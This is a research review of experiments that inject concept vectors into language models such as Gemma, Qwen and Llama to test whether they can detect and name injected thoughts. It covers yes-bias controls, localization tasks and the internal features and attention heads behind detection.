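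To study the difference, the researchers split the concepts into 242 successes, with detection rates of 32% or more, and 258 failures. Gemma may therefore miss a "success" about two times out of three. They tried a range of cut-offs and chose the one that let a linear classifier best separate the two groups of concept vectors, not one that marked a natural gap in the detection rates. The classifier sorted concepts correctly 75.6% of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. The vector alone is therefore a useful but imperfect predictor of whether Gemma will detect the concept.

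The simplest explanation would be that one direction in activation space controls detection, and that concepts succeed when their vectors point far enough along it. The natural candidate is the average vector of the concepts that succeed minus the average vector of those that fail. This direction seems to be related to factual content. When the researchers converted it into tokens, "facts" and "knowledge" scored high and "confused" and "ambiguous" scored low. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects lie towards its positive end, and those about abstract ideas or the model's own identity lie towards its negative end.

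They tested the explanation by splitting each concept vector into the part along this direction and the rest, called the residual. They then swapped one part at a time with the same part of a random concept from the opposite group.

| Vector injected | Success concepts | Failure concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along the direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Residual exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

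The direction alone does not fully explain the gap between the groups' success rates, which are 66.1% and about 8.8%. Exchanging the part along the direction closes a little under half of the gap, and exchanging the residual closes about 40%. These shares also depend on the choice of direction. When the researchers used the direction that best predicted detection rates in a regression, exchanging the part along it lowered the success rate from 65.3% to 49.6%, while exchanging the residual lowered it to 31.6%.

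Pairs of opposite vectors give another reason to reject the single direction. Macar and colleagues took two concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. If one of these vectors points towards a "yes" direction, the other points away from it, so Gemma should detect at most one. Yet it detected both injections for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of failure concepts. Gemma appears to be sensitive to disturbances in either direction along several axes, and less sensitive along others. After removing the success-failure direction, the researchers found three such axes, including one from concrete to abstract and another from emotions to careers. Detection varied with strength differently along each axis, which is fairly direct evidence that the threshold depends on the direction of the injection.

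Detection also has a threshold along the success-failure direction. The researchers started from the average failure vector and moved in steps towards the average success vector and beyond it, injecting the result each time. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at 1.15 times the distance between the two averages. Gemma therefore detects the average success vector just under 50% of the time, although it detects the success concepts about 66% of the time. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each concept, and the exchange experiment suggests that those particulars help detection. Each step also changes the length of the injected vector, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

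### Vector length, random vectors and negated vectors

The length of a concept vector predicts very little about how often it is detected. In Gemma, the rank correlation between length and detection rate was −0.15, so the better-detected vectors tended to be slightly shorter. After allowing for position along the success-failure direction, the correlation became +0.16. This does not contradict the effect of strength, because the lengths have a standard deviation of only about 21% of their average, whereas going from strength 2 to strength 4 doubles the injection. Differences in length between concepts are too small to explain detection rates that range from 0% to 100%.

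How easily the model can turn a vector into its word explains only a little more about detection. Macar and colleagues measured this by the score that a concept vector gives to the concept's name. That score had a rank correlation of 0.37 with detection, compared with 0.61 for the vector's position along the success-failure direction. Rotating failure vectors towards the nearest token vectors did not make Gemma detect them more often.

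*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* compares concepts that three smaller models locate accurately with concepts they locate poorly, at equal relative strength. Here too, the concepts differed more in how strongly the models responded to the main internal change than in the size of that change. In the attention heads that influence whether the models report a change, it was 8% to 22% larger for the accurately located concepts, while the heads' queries responded to it 20% to 80% more strongly.

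A vector's direction can matter more than its length. Opus 4.1 rarely detected random vectors even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and Gemma detected none of 150 at the relative strength that worked best for concept vectors. The gap between concept and random vectors varies by model. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of concept vectors and 9.3% of random ones, but LLaVA-1.5-7B detected 30.0% and 21.3%, so little of its detection can be specific to concepts.

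A vector need not stand for a recognizable concept to be detected, since Opus 4.1 detected negated concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones. The negative of the bread vector has no obvious meaning, and the words the model offered for negated and random vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. A negated concept vector still lies on the same line as the original, which a random vector almost certainly does not. Together with the opposite pairs in Gemma, this suggests that models detect disturbances in either direction along axes they already use to represent things.

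### Different models detect different concepts

Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, such as justice, betrayal and tradition, among the five categories of words that Lindsey compared. Gemma, by contrast, tends to do best on concrete, vivid concepts such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, and the ones it never detected include irony, karma and skepticism. It also never detected pillows or mirrors, so concreteness alone is not enough.

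Lederman and Mahowald list the ten concepts, out of 821, that each of their models detected most often. Qwen's list includes effect, statement, situation, sample and title, and Llama's includes personality, forest, privilege, coincidence and species. The two lists share no words, and neither looks much like Gemma's.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Lindsey required the model to name the concept correctly and compared his categories only at strength 2, so a category that needs a stronger injection would have looked worse than it is. But this probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers who want a set of easily detected concepts probably have to find a different set for each model.

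### What an average curve can hide

Two models can have the same pooled detection rate even if the concept affects detection in only one of them. Suppose one model always detects half of the concepts and never detects the other half, while another detects every concept half of the time. Both have a pooled rate of 50%, but detection depends entirely on the concept in the first model and not at all in the second. Telling them apart requires repeated trials with the same concept.

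Lindsey's main experiment drew concepts at random and tested each one only about once per setting. The 20% detection rate for Opus 4.1 could therefore mean that the model nearly always detects about ten concepts, that it detects each concept occasionally, or anything in between.

The data for Gemma are more extensive and fall between the two extremes. Of the 500 concepts, 382 had rates above zero and below 90%, so for most concepts the answer varies from trial to trial. But concepts still differ widely, even when every injection has the same relative strength. In one test, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five answers for each of 150 concepts, and 32.1% of the answers were clean reports. If every concept had the same chance of a clean report, about 128 of them would have produced at least one in five attempts. Only 70 did, which means those 70 succeeded in about 69% of their attempts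 on average.

Pooling can also change the shape of a curve. In the invented example below, the model goes from never detecting a concept to always detecting it in a single step, except for D, which it never detects.

| Strength | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

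At each strength, the model's answers about any single concept all agree, but the average across concepts rises steadily, as if the model gradually became better at noticing injections. Half of the highest average is 37.5%, which puts the pooled threshold at about 2.5. That threshold suits B but is too high for A and too low for C. D has no threshold because its highest rate is zero. The average curve therefore makes a miss on D at strength 3 look borderline, even though the model was never close to reporting D.

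The choice of concepts also affects the average. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so its accuracy figures would probably be lower for an unselected list.

Finding the threshold for a particular concept takes repeated trials at several strengths. Macar and colleagues ran enough trials per concept, but they describe rates for individual concepts only at strength 4. The rate of zero for "monuments" may mean that the concept needs a stronger injection, or that Gemma's answers would become garbled as the strength increased before it ever reported an injection.

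## Whether a yes reports the injection or a side effect of it

A stronger injection can make a model answer "yes, I detect an injected thought" more often even if it has detected nothing. The vector might push the model towards yes on every question, or make it more likely to agree with whatever a researcher suggests. Or the model might detect a disturbance but be unable to identify it as an injection or identify the concept. Any of these would make the measured detection rate rise with injection strength, so researchers have tested for them by injecting the same vectors while asking control questions about something else.

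### A push towards yes on any question

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accuracy on a detection test rose with injection strength for reasons unrelated to detection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, with YES or NO as the possible answers. They then compared the logits for the two answers. Without an injection, the logit for YES was 3.96 below the logit for NO. They subtracted this baseline, so any shift towards YES on an injection trial counted as a success. For injections at layer 0, accuracy on this measure rose from 59.5% at strength 1 to 97.3% at strength 5, where guessing would give 50%.

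The same injections had almost the same effect on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the average shift towards YES was 3.19 logits on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 logits on average. The 97.3% figure also overstates how readily the model would have reported the injection. A shift of 3.19 from a baseline of −3.96 leaves NO ahead by 0.77 logits, so on average the model still leaned towards denying it.

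An appendix to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same correlation for a different set of layers and strengths and concludes that the yes answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection. That conclusion does not follow, because the shift toward yes is just as large when the question is whether 1 + 1 = 3. The paper's main text treats this shift as a bias.

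Larger models do much better on this control. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 questions of this kind and, according to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found no increase in yes answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeats the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 20 questions, injecting the ten concepts that each model detected most often. Each model got 750 injection trials per question. Without an injection, Qwen correctly answered no to 18 of the questions. With an injection, it said yes more than 3% of the time to only one of those 18, whether it had a special interest in fruits (22.7%). Llama's only exception was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

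### Why a low yes rate can hide a large shift

*Introspection or entropy* objects that counting yes answers is the wrong test. If d is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and the model has to choose between those two answers, then

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The effect of a given shift in d depends heavily on d's starting value. In the invented example below, an injection adds 4 logits to d for both questions.

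| Question | d before | d after | Yes before | Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | +1 | 4.7% | 73% |

A researcher who counted answers would conclude that the model detects injections and has no yes-bias, even though the injection had exactly the same effect on both questions. The post therefore compares logits directly, in 14 open models. On average, injections moved the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards yes than the factual questions, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But some models showed large differences, in both directions. The detection question moved 4.14 logits further in Qwen-1.7B and 3.27 further in Llama-3B, while the factual questions moved 2.83 further in Qwen-32B. The almost perfect match in Llama-3.1-8B is evidently not typical of open models.

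The post proposes that injections make models less certain, pushing d towards zero from either side. To test this, its author also asked questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injections pushed these answers towards no, which a simple bias towards yes could not cause. The results for individual models were noisy, and in Mistral-123B the answers to obvious yes questions moved further towards yes. Across questions, though, the starting value of d largely predicted the shift. The tests of Qwen3-235B showed a similar pattern. Without an injection, Qwen wrongly said yes when asked whether a household fire can destroy a diamond. Under injection it said yes in only 51.5% of trials, although garbled answers may account for part of the drop.

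Loss of certainty can't fully explain detection. If an injection only moves d towards zero, the probability of yes can't exceed 50%. Yet for dozens of concepts, Gemma-3-27B reports the injection in at least 90% of trials, so something must have pushed d well past zero, in favour of yes.

There is also direct evidence against the idea that detection questions differ only in starting closer to the point where the answer switches from no to yes. Lederman and Mahowald converted the activations at intermediate layers into probabilities for "yes" and "no" and tracked the ratio of yes to no, which carries the same information as a difference in logits. On the unrelated questions, injections mostly left the ratio at or below its normal level. On the detection question, they raised it greatly, even in trials where the model went on to say no. The ratio can still change between these layers and the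 final answer, but the results do not fit the idea that injection shifts every question toward yes by the same amount.

A commenter on the post also objected that the injection continued while the models answered and may have added noise to the logits. The commenter's own group stops the injection before the reply. Stopping it matters a lot for naming the concept but probably less for detection, since Qwen3-235B detected injections about as often when they ended with the user's question as when they continued through the reply.

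### Yes to false claims in the same format

Unlike a question about snakes, the detection question follows an announcement about altering the model's internals. Injection might make the model more likely to go along with such an announcement while it still answers ordinary questions correctly.

Lederman and Mahowald tested this by keeping the announcement but changing its content. In one version, the researcher told Qwen he could give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands that it could feel. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes in 29% of coherent trials. In another version, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with the same injection it said yes in 16.3% of coherent trials.

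Both rates were below the detection rate at the layers concerned, which averaged 53.9% over the five strengths at layer 30. The rate for hands is still more than half of that, so a good part of the detection rate could come from Qwen's general willingness to accept odd claims about itself. Lederman and Mahowald take the gap as evidence of real access to internal states, and point out that Qwen is readier to accept an injected thought, which a researcher can produce, than a physical sensation, which a researcher cannot. But plausibility could explain the gap just as well, because a model that has noticed nothing might still find an injected thought easier to believe in than a pair of hands.

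A better control question would be as plausible as the original but still have "no" as its sensible answer. Asking about another model comes close. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, an injected model answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

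At some early layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald read this as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt about a conversation with itself, its yes rate at the early layers was also low, and they lost confidence in that reading. Prompt length had probably caused most of the difference.

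They then wrote a short version, in which the researcher tells Qwen that he may inject thoughts into a second participant called Chat. Qwen said yes about Chat far more often than it had about the model in the long transcript, but in many cases significantly less often than about itself. This is the best of their controls because it roughly matches the original in length and plausibility. It shows a smaller first-person advantage than the long transcript did, and the unfamiliar participant may have confused Qwen.

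However, a yes about Chat could have a cause other than agreeableness. The researchers had injected a concept into Qwen, and if the model detected something odd but could not tell where it came from, it might well attribute it to Chat.

### Something odd, or something injected

In the standard experiment, only the injection trials are unusual, so a model could score well by detecting any oddity, without detecting that its activations were changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separate these two abilities with a third kind of trial, which they call the gaslight condition. They leave the activations alone and put a long passage before the question, telling the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and must relate everything to it.

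When the models had to choose between reporting an injected thought and reporting no injection, they often classified the gaslight trials as injections. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary controls. Llama-3.1-8B reported an injected thought in 32.9% of gaslight trials, 35.8% of real injections and 19.6% of controls. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to Gemma because the injections were at layer 8, and its best results in other studies come from its middle layers.

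Singh and colleagues then told the models about all three kinds of trial and asked which one they were in. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers under one of two wordings, as percentages of each kind of trial.

| What the researchers did | Model answers "no change" | Model answers "injected thought" | Model answers "changed prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
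| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model usually reported that something had changed, but its answers about what had changed were almost evenly split. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports reflect sensitivity to irregularities in general. The other models did no better. Llama-3.1-8B performed close to chance, and Qwen2.5-72B almost always answered that nothing had changed.

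The 70B model's results are slightly less negative than that conclusion suggests. It answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a changed prompt. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, it would have been right 44.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Results varied widely between concepts, but there is some sign that the model distinguished injections from changed prompts.

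The bottom row of the table is also hard to interpret as a failure of introspection. The model only has to read the passage about the obsession to know that the researcher changed the prompt. It still answered "no change" in 55% of these trials, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in all of them. A model that cannot classify a change it can read has probably not understood what "changing the prompt" means in this experiment, and the same misunderstanding may explain its confusion about injections.

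Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in their strong sense, which requires a second-order computation in which the model represents something about one of its own internal states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could be very accurate without any such representation. They therefore want evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers.

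*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* disputes the premise that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. It argues that detection can be the first stage of introspection, because a model that notices an abnormal internal state and then reports it can meet all four of Lindsey's criteria. The two groups agree on much of the evidence and disagree mainly about how strictly to define "introspection."

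The papers disagree about whether the detector is generic. Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors at the same relative strength, and the models reported a change about as often as they did without any injection. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, the rates were 3.37% with random vectors and 3.33% without injection. A detector for any large disturbance should have responded to the random vectors. But the comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers chose the concepts, the layer and the strength for good results and did not select the random vectors. The result excludes a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, but not one that responds to several kinds of oddity, including odd text.

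### Detection without knowing the concept

Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word. When asked to name a word with no injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the same request. Qwen's other wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant on average than the injected concepts. The model seems to fall back on familiar, pleasant things when it has to name a thought it cannot identify.

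Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model can tell that something happened but not what. They argue that a model with partial access to the concept would make wrong guesses related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Their grading method weakens this argument, because the grading model was told to accept any related word as correct. It would have counted "river" as a success, so near misses could hardly appear among the wrong guesses. But even with such generous grading, both models were rarely marked correct, so there cannot have been many near misses.

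The timing of the guesses is more persuasive. In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong words appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct words came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. The decision to say yes or no was often clear from the first token. If the model had identified the concept when it detected it, the right word should have come as early as the wrong ones. The delay fits a process in which the model first says yes, and the vector, still acting on each new token, then gradually pushes the reply towards the word for the injected concept. *Introspection or entropy* calls this concept leakage.

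In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread", for example, for no reason. This increased correct naming more than detection. For injections at layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest increase in its detection rate at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Without an injection, the stray word produced no false alarms, which suggests that the models do not say yes merely because their earlier output contains something strange.

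*Introspection or entropy* tests this by asking models whether they detect a thought about a named concept, such as oceans. The injected vector represents either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models shifted significantly more towards yes with the matching vector than with the mismatched one.

The choice of injected vector still strongly affects whether a model says yes. Gemma reports some concepts almost every time and others never, and most models respond to concept vectors far more than to random ones. The experiments call into question whether the model can then use information about the vector to say which concept it was.

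For the same reason, a correct name adds less evidence than it seems to that the yes reports the injection. The vector is still active when the model names the concept, so it can supply the right word. Lindsey's rule that the yes must come before the word does not prevent this.

### Asking where instead of whether

Localization tasks avoid the problem of yes-bias by removing the yes-or-no question. The researcher shows the model several numbered sentences, injects a concept while the model reads one of them, and asks which one it was. The answer is the number with the highest logit. If the injection raises every number's logit by the same amount b, the choice stays the same:

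the j with the highest logit(j) + b = the j with the highest logit(j)

A general push toward answering yes cannot favor sentence 6 over sentence 3. The model may pick some numbers more often regardless of where the injection is, so the researcher injects each sentence in turn and averages the results.

Llama-3.1-8B, which had failed the yes-or-no control, did well on this task when the injection was in an early layer. Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model chose the correct sentence in 88% of trials with an injection at layer 2 and strength 5, 76% at layer 3 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. For injections at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance. With early injections, it also did well at identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

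*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* extends the task to six models. At their best settings, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters localized injections in about 65% and 88% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. A model with 1 billion parameters did no better than guessing. In the ten-sentence version, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 16.8% across many layers and strengths, so the ability depends heavily on the setting.

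Localization does not measure whether a model would report an injection. The full prompt from Hahami and colleagues includes the start of the model's answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply a number. Because it cannot deny the injection, there are no misses in the usual sense and no false alarms. A high score shows that information about the injection reaches the answer, but a model could have that information and still say no when asked without the "yes" already written.

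The injection might also make one sentence stand out. Hahami and colleagues attribute the result to general-purpose attention that picks out the disturbed sentence, with no special mechanism for introspection. If so, the model might choose the same sentence when asked which one is the most important or the most surprising. Asking such questions under the same injections would test this, just as the factual questions test for yes-bias.

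Zou and colleagues add the missing option to answer no. Their models see ten labeled words and either name the altered one or answer "none". The results below are averaged over six ways of labeling the words.

| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

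All three models located injections and usually recognized when there was none. Neither a bias toward yes nor a preference for one number could explain this combination. But the results depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

When one of the ten words was replaced with a different word, without an injection, the models named the replacement in only 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, depending on the model and labels. This is a weak counter to the gaslight result, because one more arbitrary word in a list of arbitrary words is not particularly odd, whereas a page of text about an obsession is.

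### What remains of the strength curve

Researchers usually measure the false-alarm rate without an injection, so it cannot correct a detection curve for these side effects. Because a bias toward yes can grow with injection strength, each point on the curve needs its own control, such as how often the model answers yes to a false but equally plausible question under the same injection. The hypothetical rates below show how this control could change the curve.

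| Strength | Yes to the detection question | Yes to a false question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The raw rate is still rising at strength 6, while the difference has already begun to fall. Subtraction also lowers the detection threshold, the strength at which the curve reaches half its maximum, from about 3.3 to 2.6 if the rates change in a straight line between strengths. The correction is rough, since a model that notices an injection may also become more suggestible, but it is better than treating every yes as a detection.

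For Llama-3.1-8B, such a correction removes the yes-or-no curve, although the localization results show that the model has some information about early injections. For Qwen3-235B, a detection effect remains at the early layers and at strengths 5 and 6, where the model said yes to the detection question more often than to any of the false claims. Its size is uncertain because the claims about hands and about Chat also drew many yes answers. At many other layers, Qwen's yes rate may owe little or nothing to detection. Neither a loss of certainty nor a high false-alarm rate can explain the concepts that Gemma-3-27B reports nearly every time, but the gaslight trials leave open what its yes means, and it may mean only that something is unusual.

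These doubts apply less to the results at low injection strengths. A bias towards yes can make a miss look like a detection, but it cannot produce a denial. If weak injections also cause this bias, the published miss rates understate how many injections go unnoticed.

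## How the model turns an injection into a yes or a no

Gemma-3-27B answers no to the detection question by default, and an injection leads to a yes mainly by weakening the activity behind that no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this process through the layers after the injection, where hundreds of thousands of small signals respond to the injected vector and together suppress a much smaller group that promotes "no". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* finds a different arrangement in three smaller models, where a few dozen attention heads control whether the model reports a change. Attention heads are the parallel units within an attention layer that move information between tokens.

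Both groups used activation patching. The researcher runs the model twice on the same text, once with an injection and once without (the clean run), then copies one component's activity from one run into the other. If the component helps produce a yes, copying its clean activity into the injected run should make yes answers rarer, and copying its injected activity into the clean run should make them more common.

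Macar and colleagues first injected concepts at layer 37 and replaced the output of each later attention layer and MLP, one at a time, with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into a run without one. The same MLP had the largest effect for injections at layer 29, while replacing any one attention layer made little difference.

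### Gate features

The researchers used transcoders to analyze the MLPs. A transcoder is a separate network trained to approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features. Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it is on, and a fixed direction that it adds to the residual stream. The published transcoders for Gemma have about 262,000 features per layer.

The researchers then scored every feature by how far it moves the answer towards yes or no:

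score of f = activation of f × (direction of f · (u(Yes) − u(No)))

Here u(Yes) and u(No) are the vectors used to score those two tokens. A feature with a negative score promotes "no". The 200 features with the most negative scores became the gate candidates. The top candidate, at layer 45, is normally active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "oh no".

Gate features are most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls as the concept vector is added (positive strength) or subtracted (negative strength) more strongly, so a plot of activity against strength forms an inverted V. For the top gate, the correlation between activity and the absolute value of the strength was −0.85.

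Restoring the gates' clean activity in injected runs cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their injected activity into clean runs made Gemma falsely report an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. In both tests, the researchers changed the gates only at the last token of the prompt, so Gemma seems to settle much of the decision before its reply begins. Naming the concept depends less on the gates. When the researchers wrote the "yes" for it, Gemma named the concept in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% once they restored the gates' clean activity.

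Part of the drop in detection follows from how the researchers chose the gates, since turning up features that promote "no" should produce more denials whatever their usual role. In a more informative test, Macar and colleagues made the same changes to the 200 features that most promote "yes", and neither change had a meaningful effect on detection. Gemma's "yes" therefore seems to depend on weakening the features that promote "no", which counts against the idea that the vector simply pushes the answer towards "yes".

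Injections might still weaken "no" in general. The top gate responds to many kinds of "no", most of which have nothing to do with injected thoughts. An injection might also reduce this gate's activity during a factual question, and the model could still answer correctly because information about the subject stored in the model also supports "no". Measuring the gates' activity during factual questions, with the same injections, would test this.

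### Evidence carriers

A single feature cannot produce an inverted V directly from the injected vector. Its activation depends on how far its input points along one direction. As the strength goes from negative to positive, the input moves along a straight line, so the activation can only keep rising or keep falling. For the gate to peak in the middle, earlier features must respond to the injection and feed into it.

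Macar and colleagues looked for features that become steadily more active as injection strength rises and whose output directions oppose the gates. They call these weak evidence carriers. Carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to particular concepts. For example, a geology feature responds to the "granite" vector, and an astronomy feature responds to "constellations". Others respond to many different vectors, including several that normally mark interjections and informal changes of subject.

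Removing the injection's effect on the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity. At strength 4, it rose from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950 across six example concepts. The most influential 5% of the carriers accounted for much of the increase, and features with little connection to the gate had almost no effect on it. Results were similar for two other gates.

Each carrier contributes very little to the answer. The researchers had to restore 441,000 of them, about 7% of all the features in those layers, to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Restoring so many features also erases part of the injection, so this drop is weaker evidence for a specific mechanism than the rise in the gate.

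The carriers also do not fully explain the gates' effect. If they alone caused the gates' fall, copying them into a clean run should produce at least as many reports as copying the gates. Copying the carriers produced reports in only about 10.5% of trials, compared with up to 25.1% for the gates. Something else probably helps lower the gates, possibly the injected vector itself, which stays in the residual stream and reaches the layer-45 MLP directly.

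A second method gives similar results without choosing features in advance. It uses the chain rule to divide the effect of the strength s on the answer L among the features:

∂L/∂s = sum over features f of (∂L/∂A(f)) × (∂A(f)/∂s), plus an error term

A(f) is the activation of feature f. The first factor measures how much the feature affects the answer, and the second measures how much the injection affects the feature. The sum covers the features of one layer, and the error term is the part of the activity that those features do not capture. For the "bread" vector, the researchers added up these contributions as the injection increased from zero to full strength. The top gate stood out again, and it received input from both food-related features and features unrelated to bread.

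### How a steady rise produces a threshold

Two carriers and one gate are enough to show how the parts could work together. Suppose one carrier responds to positive strengths and the other to negative ones:

c₊ = max(0, α) and c₋ = max(0, −α)

Both suppress a gate whose activity without an injection is G. If w measures how strongly they do so, the gate's activity is

g = max(0, G − w(c₊ + c₋)) = max(0, G − w|α|)

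This is an inverted V. It may also explain why Gemma could detect two opposite vectors, since different carriers can respond to each and suppress the same gate.

Suppose G is 10 and the YES logit minus the NO logit is 4 − g. The table compares two invented concepts. The carriers for concept A suppress the gate strongly (w = 2), and those for concept B suppress it weakly (w = 0.5).

| Strength | Gate, concept A | Yes, concept A | Gate, concept B | Yes, concept B |
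|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 1.8% | 9.5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | 9 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 8.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 8 | 1.8% |

With concept A, the gate falls by the same amount at every step, but the yes rate stays low at first and then climbs quickly. The steep part comes from converting logits into probabilities. A yes becomes as likely as a no when the gate has fallen to 4, which happens at the strength

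α* = (G − 4) / w

This gives a threshold of 3 for concept A and 12 for concept B. If the model's replies become incoherent at strength 8, it will never report concept B, even though every injection lowers the gate.

The real circuit has many gates, and w is unlikely to stay constant as the strength changes. But such an arrangement would produce the S-shaped curve that Macar and colleagues measured between their average failure and success vectors. The gates explain only the rising half of the detection curve. At high strengths they should push the answer further toward yes, but reports become rarer because the reply breaks down.

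### Concepts that leave the gate too high

Macar and colleagues give the same explanation for the concepts Gemma rarely detects as for concept B. The carriers respond to these concepts too, but they don't suppress the gate enough, so Gemma still gives its default answer, "no".

The direct evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between the top gate's activity and the detection rate was −0.23, so the gate's activity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in detection rate. At strength 4, its activity was between about 1,700 and 2,300 for all six example concepts, from trees, which Gemma almost always detected, to monuments, which it never detected. Small differences in activity could matter if the threshold is steep, but other gates probably contribute too.

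Larger groups of features predict detection much better than the top gate alone. A set of 4,500 features from the layers after the injection accounted for 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for the concept vectors themselves and 31% for their position along the success-failure direction. Whether Gemma reports a concept evidently depends on how the later layers process the vector, and the top gate reflects only a small part of that processing.

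### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues used a localization task, in which the model says which of ten words was altered or answers "none", and examined the activity at the last token of the prompt in each layer. In the middle layers, this activity already differed between trials in which the model would name a position and trials in which it would answer "none". The activity showed which word they had altered only in later layers, after a sudden jump between two neighboring layers. They therefore searched the middle layers for attention heads that affect whether the model reports a change, and the layer of the jump for heads that affect which position it names.

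For the first search, the researchers trained an on-off switch for every head in the middle layers and kept the combination of 32 heads that had the greatest effect when patched together. These 32 heads, called the gate heads, make up 3% to 4% of the heads in each model. The table gives averages over six ways of labeling the words.

| Model | "None" in injected runs | With gate heads restored to clean | Position named in clean runs | With gate heads copied from injected runs |
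|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Restoring the gate heads removed 85% to 94% of the injection's effect on how often the models named a position, and copying them into clean runs reproduced 60% to 86% of it. For the gate features in Gemma-3-27B, the figures are about 74% and 64%. The researchers searched separately for the heads to restore and the heads to copy, and the two sets of 32 shared only 16 to 18 heads, so "gate heads" does not refer to one fixed group.

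Router heads are much rarer. When the researchers restored each head separately, only one in Llama and two in each of the other models caused a large drop in correct answers. After an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. Forcing them to attend to the token after a different word often changed the answer to that word's position. Averaged over the labelings, Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the original position in 28%.

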